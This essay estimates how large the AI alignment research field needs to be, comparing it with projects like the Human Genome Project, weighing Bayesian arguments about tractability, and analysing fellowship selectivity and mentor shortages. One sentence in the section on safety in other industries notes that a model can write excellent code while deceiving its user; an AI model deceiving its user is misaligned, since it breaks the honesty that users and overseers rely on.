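Knowing that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by 300 to one doesn't tell us how many alignment researchers the world needs. A reader of Hilton's 2023 estimate raised this problem, saying they couldn't tell from 80,000 Hours' account of AI risk whether the charity wanted the number of people working on it to grow from 400 to 500 or to 500,000.

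In theory, the field is big enough once an additional researcher would do just as much good in her next-best job. Suppose returns are logarithmic, and someone who joins a field of 600 does ten times as much good there as she would elsewhere. That advantage disappears when the field reaches 6,000 people, or 1,200 if she does only twice as much good. Nobody knows the true multiple, so people who want a target usually look at how many people other big projects needed.

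### Other large projects

McAleese made such a comparison in the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He got his figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

| Project | Researchers and engineers | Wider workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 | None |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | About 2,000 | About 3,000 more in manufacturing and logistics |
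| Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003 | About 3,000, at some 20 major centres | Not given |
| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | About 2,000 | About 5,000 in total |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, since 1994 | About 3,000 on site | About 15,000 collaborators worldwide |
| Apollo programme | Not given separately | About 400,000 in total |

McAleese treated Newton and Apollo as the extremes. He concluded from the other four cases that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, and he suggested a few thousand FTEs as the minimum for alignment.

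The projects support the first conclusion better than the second. The Human Genome Project succeeded with about 3,000 researchers, but it might also have succeeded with 1,000. McAleese also chose famous projects, and famous projects are mostly ones that succeeded, so his list can't show how often a few thousand people try something and fail. ITER is unfinished, so it doesn't yet count as a success or a failure.

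The Human Genome Project is the closest match to alignment research, since it was research and took more than a decade. But its members knew what they had to produce, and they could divide the genome among the centres. The vaccine makers could test their product in a trial. Alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, and they can't safely test one on a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo is the weakest match, because most of its workforce built hardware.

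The table also leaves out time. If all 3,000 genome researchers had worked full time for 13 years, which they surely didn't, they would have put in 39,000 researcher-years. The vaccine took 2,000 people about a year, though they drew on decades of earlier research. Alignment researchers have put in about 3,100 researcher-years so far, which is more than the vaccine took but less than a tenth of the genome's upper limit. At 21% annual growth, the total would reach 39,000 in about 2039.

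Whether alignment is far from "a few thousand" researchers depends on who is counted. McAleese's estimate of 604 FTEs would reach 3,000 in about 2034 if it grew 21% a year. The loosest defensible count, 2,600, is already close to that. It may also be the fairer comparison with the genome figure, which probably includes people who worked part-time or only for a few years.

80,000 Hours' comparison with the Nature Conservancy and the World Health Organisation shows that AI risk gets less labour than some other causes, but not how many researchers alignment needs. Most jobs at a conservation charity aren't research jobs, and protecting a forest takes wardens no matter how well people understand forests. When one reader of McAleese's 2025 count suggested comparing it with the number of people in green jobs, another similarly objected that those aren't research jobs.

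A different reader accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought it much worse to have too few than too many. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 researchers and the world recruits 10,000. At $300,000 a year each, the 9,000 surplus researchers cost $2.7 billion a year, which anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously would rather pay than be short of researchers. This is a good reason for governments and funders to aim high, but it should matter less to one person choosing a job, because she has already included the size of the catastrophe under importance and would be counting it twice. The argument also assumes that the field could put 10,000 people to work.

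### Safety work in other industries

Another way to set a target would be to copy the share of research that nuclear power, aviation or drug development gives to safety. But it is hard to decide whom to count. In a drug trial, the same doctors measure whether a medicine works and whether it harms patients. An engineer who calculates how much load a wing can bear is doing both design and safety work. Counting only people with "safety" in their job titles would miss these doctors and engineers, and could make aviation seem to neglect safety as much as AI does.

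A ratio of one safety specialist to 300 builders would be less alarming if the builders did most of the safety work themselves, as some AI researchers do. But a wing has to hold up under a normal load to be a good wing, while a model can write excellent code and still deceive its user. How much the builders' ordinary work improves safety therefore matters more than whether the ratio is unusual.

### A problem that few people have tried to solve

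Aschenbrenner argued on For Our Posterity that slow progress by so few people is almost no evidence that alignment is intractable. One reader who discussed his post went further, giving the 300:1 ratio as the reason to still have hope and writing that humanity had not yet tried to solve alignment.

Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, shows when Aschenbrenner is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and that if it is, the work done so far had a 10% chance of solving it. After learning that nobody has solved it, she should lower her 50% to

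(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If the work so far had a 50% chance of succeeding, she should lower her estimate to 33%. So we learn little from the failure of a small effort if the problem needed a much larger one, as Aschenbrenner assumed.

But this argument is only a reason not to lower the estimate. Someone who began with a 5% chance that alignment is solvable would still put it at nearly 5% after hearing that only 300 people had tried. A hopeful reader needs another reason to think the problem is solvable, such as Aschenbrenner's point that researchers can now run experiments on it.

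Several readers thought there was no such reason. One argued that even a proven method for systems at one level of ability might fail at the next. Another thought alignment was harder than capabilities research in principle, because a capabilities researcher needs to find only one way to improve a system, while an alignment researcher has to find all the ways it could go wrong. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a reply to his later report, argues that alignment research is too unlikely to make vastly superhuman AI safe in the near future for anyone to build a plan on it, and favours pursuing several options in parallel. If that is right, some of the people the ratio might persuade to become alignment researchers would do more good working on policy.

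A solvable problem can also be hard to divide among researchers. Suppose 300 people would need ten years, and five of those years go to steps that must be done in order because each new idea depends on the last. Doubling the field would halve only the other five years, so the work would take seven and a half. It would take at least five years however many people joined. If dangerous systems were four years away, recruiting alone couldn't solve the problem in time.

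### Too many applicants and too few senior people

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI would love to hire more alignment researchers but that few great ones were available. A reader who had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team replied that it had a small, fixed number of posts. The reader also thought outsiders would struggle to become better candidates without access to models near the cutting edge. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both, as junior people compete for places while organisations struggle to fill senior posts.

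Alignment research programmes turn away most of their applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that completed applications rose from 878 for its seventh cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, which ran in summer 2026. According to a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, is less selective and accepted about 18% in one recent round.

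AI safety jobs are harder to get than the number of fellowships suggests. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 openings that eight AI safety organisations advertised in June 2026. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles such as director or head of department. The sample is small, includes jobs outside research, and misses posts that organisations fill through people they know.

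The 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 far outnumber the new posts. If McAleese's 604 FTEs grow by 21%, the field gains about 127 in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. If the loose count of 2,600 grows at the same rate, the field gains one for every four or five. Some fellows already have jobs or go back to a PhD, and people who leave the field create vacancies, so competition is less severe than these ratios imply. Even so, the field, though small, probably does not have work for everyone who wants to join it.

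MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find the reason. Technical organisations said they were short of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before supervision suffers, so an organisation with money to spend may still be unable to hire anyone who needs much supervision. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had reached internal headcount limits.

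These are impressions from a few interviews, and MATS trains people for the field, so it has an interest in concluding that the field needs more trained people. But MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 and only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. So people willing to mentor are not scarce, but MATS is short of mentors it rates highly, or of the money and staff to use the others.

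Money reaches the field slowly for a similar reason. The spring 2026 review put the number of people who make grants in AI safety at 30 to 60 worldwide, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if 60 people distributed only $200 million, each would have to place more than $3 million a year on average. Some grantmakers have said that good proposals go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. More than half of the charitable money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so a project that doesn't suit it may struggle to get funded. A donor can help relieve the shortage of grantmakers, unlike a student applying for her first research post.

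The shortages also change faster than people can retrain. MATS found in its 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, that the large AI companies wanted people with machine learning experience to work through a backlog of experiments. In the 2025 interviews, organisations still wanted such people but expected AI to take over much of that work. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, partly because beginners often miss bad AI-written code that experienced engineers notice. Most of the technical organisations thought that within two years they would put more value on people who can start new lines of research.

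### A worked example

MATS's summer 2026 cohort shows how a small field can have little use for a typical applicant but a great deal of use for someone else. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows for each mentor.

Let one unit be the good done by giving a place to an average fellow, and suppose that giving it to someone on the waiting list would do 0.9 units, an invented figure. The gap is probably small, because application materials predict performance poorly. MATS (2026) found that in three earlier cohorts these materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A good score on the coding test helped people get in but did not predict how well they did afterwards.

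An applicant with the average 5.7% chance of an offer would, if accepted, add only the 0.1-unit difference between herself and the person who would otherwise have had the place. Her expected contribution is 0.057 × 0.1, or about 0.006 units. An additional mentor lets MATS take 1.2 people from the waiting list, each adding 0.9 units, for a total of about 1.1 units.

| Person | Calculation | Units added |
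|---|---|---|
| Applicant with the average chance of an offer | 5.7% × (1 − 0.9) | 0.006 |
| Strong applicant with an even chance | 50% × (1 − 0.9) | 0.05 |
| Applicant ten times as good as the average fellow, certain of an offer | 10 − 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Additional mentor | 1.2 × 0.9 | 1.1 |

Although both join the same field at the same time, the mentor adds nearly 190 times as much as the average applicant, because the mentor increases the number of researchers while the applicant takes a place that the next person would have filled.

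The 190 depends heavily on the invented 90%. If people on the waiting list would do only half as much as the average fellow, the applicant adds 0.029 units and the mentor 0.6, a ratio of about 21. MATS would also have to take the mentor in addition to the others, and she would give up some of her own research. Under the terms MATS (2026) advertises for winter 2027, a technical fellow can receive $6,400 a month to live on and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Over 12 weeks, that is about $60,000 per fellow, or just over $70,000 for the 1.2 extra fellows, before housing, meals and travel.

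The third row is the best argument for applying anyway. A few people are probably far better than the average fellow, and they may not know it. Selection also goes wrong for reasons unrelated to ability. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant describes being rejected by SPAR, then hearing from two mentors who were surprised by the decision. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the applicant got a place after all. A rejection in the final stages is weaker evidence about an applicant's ability than it seems.

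The example also treats the number of mentors as fixed, which is true only in the short run. A field that trains too few juniors now will be short of mentors in five years. An applicant who expects to supervise others later should give herself some credit for that, but again only for the difference between her and the person who would have taken her place. If AI takes over junior work as quickly as the organisations in the MATS interviews expect, fewer of today's juniors will get the years of practice that made their mentors useful.
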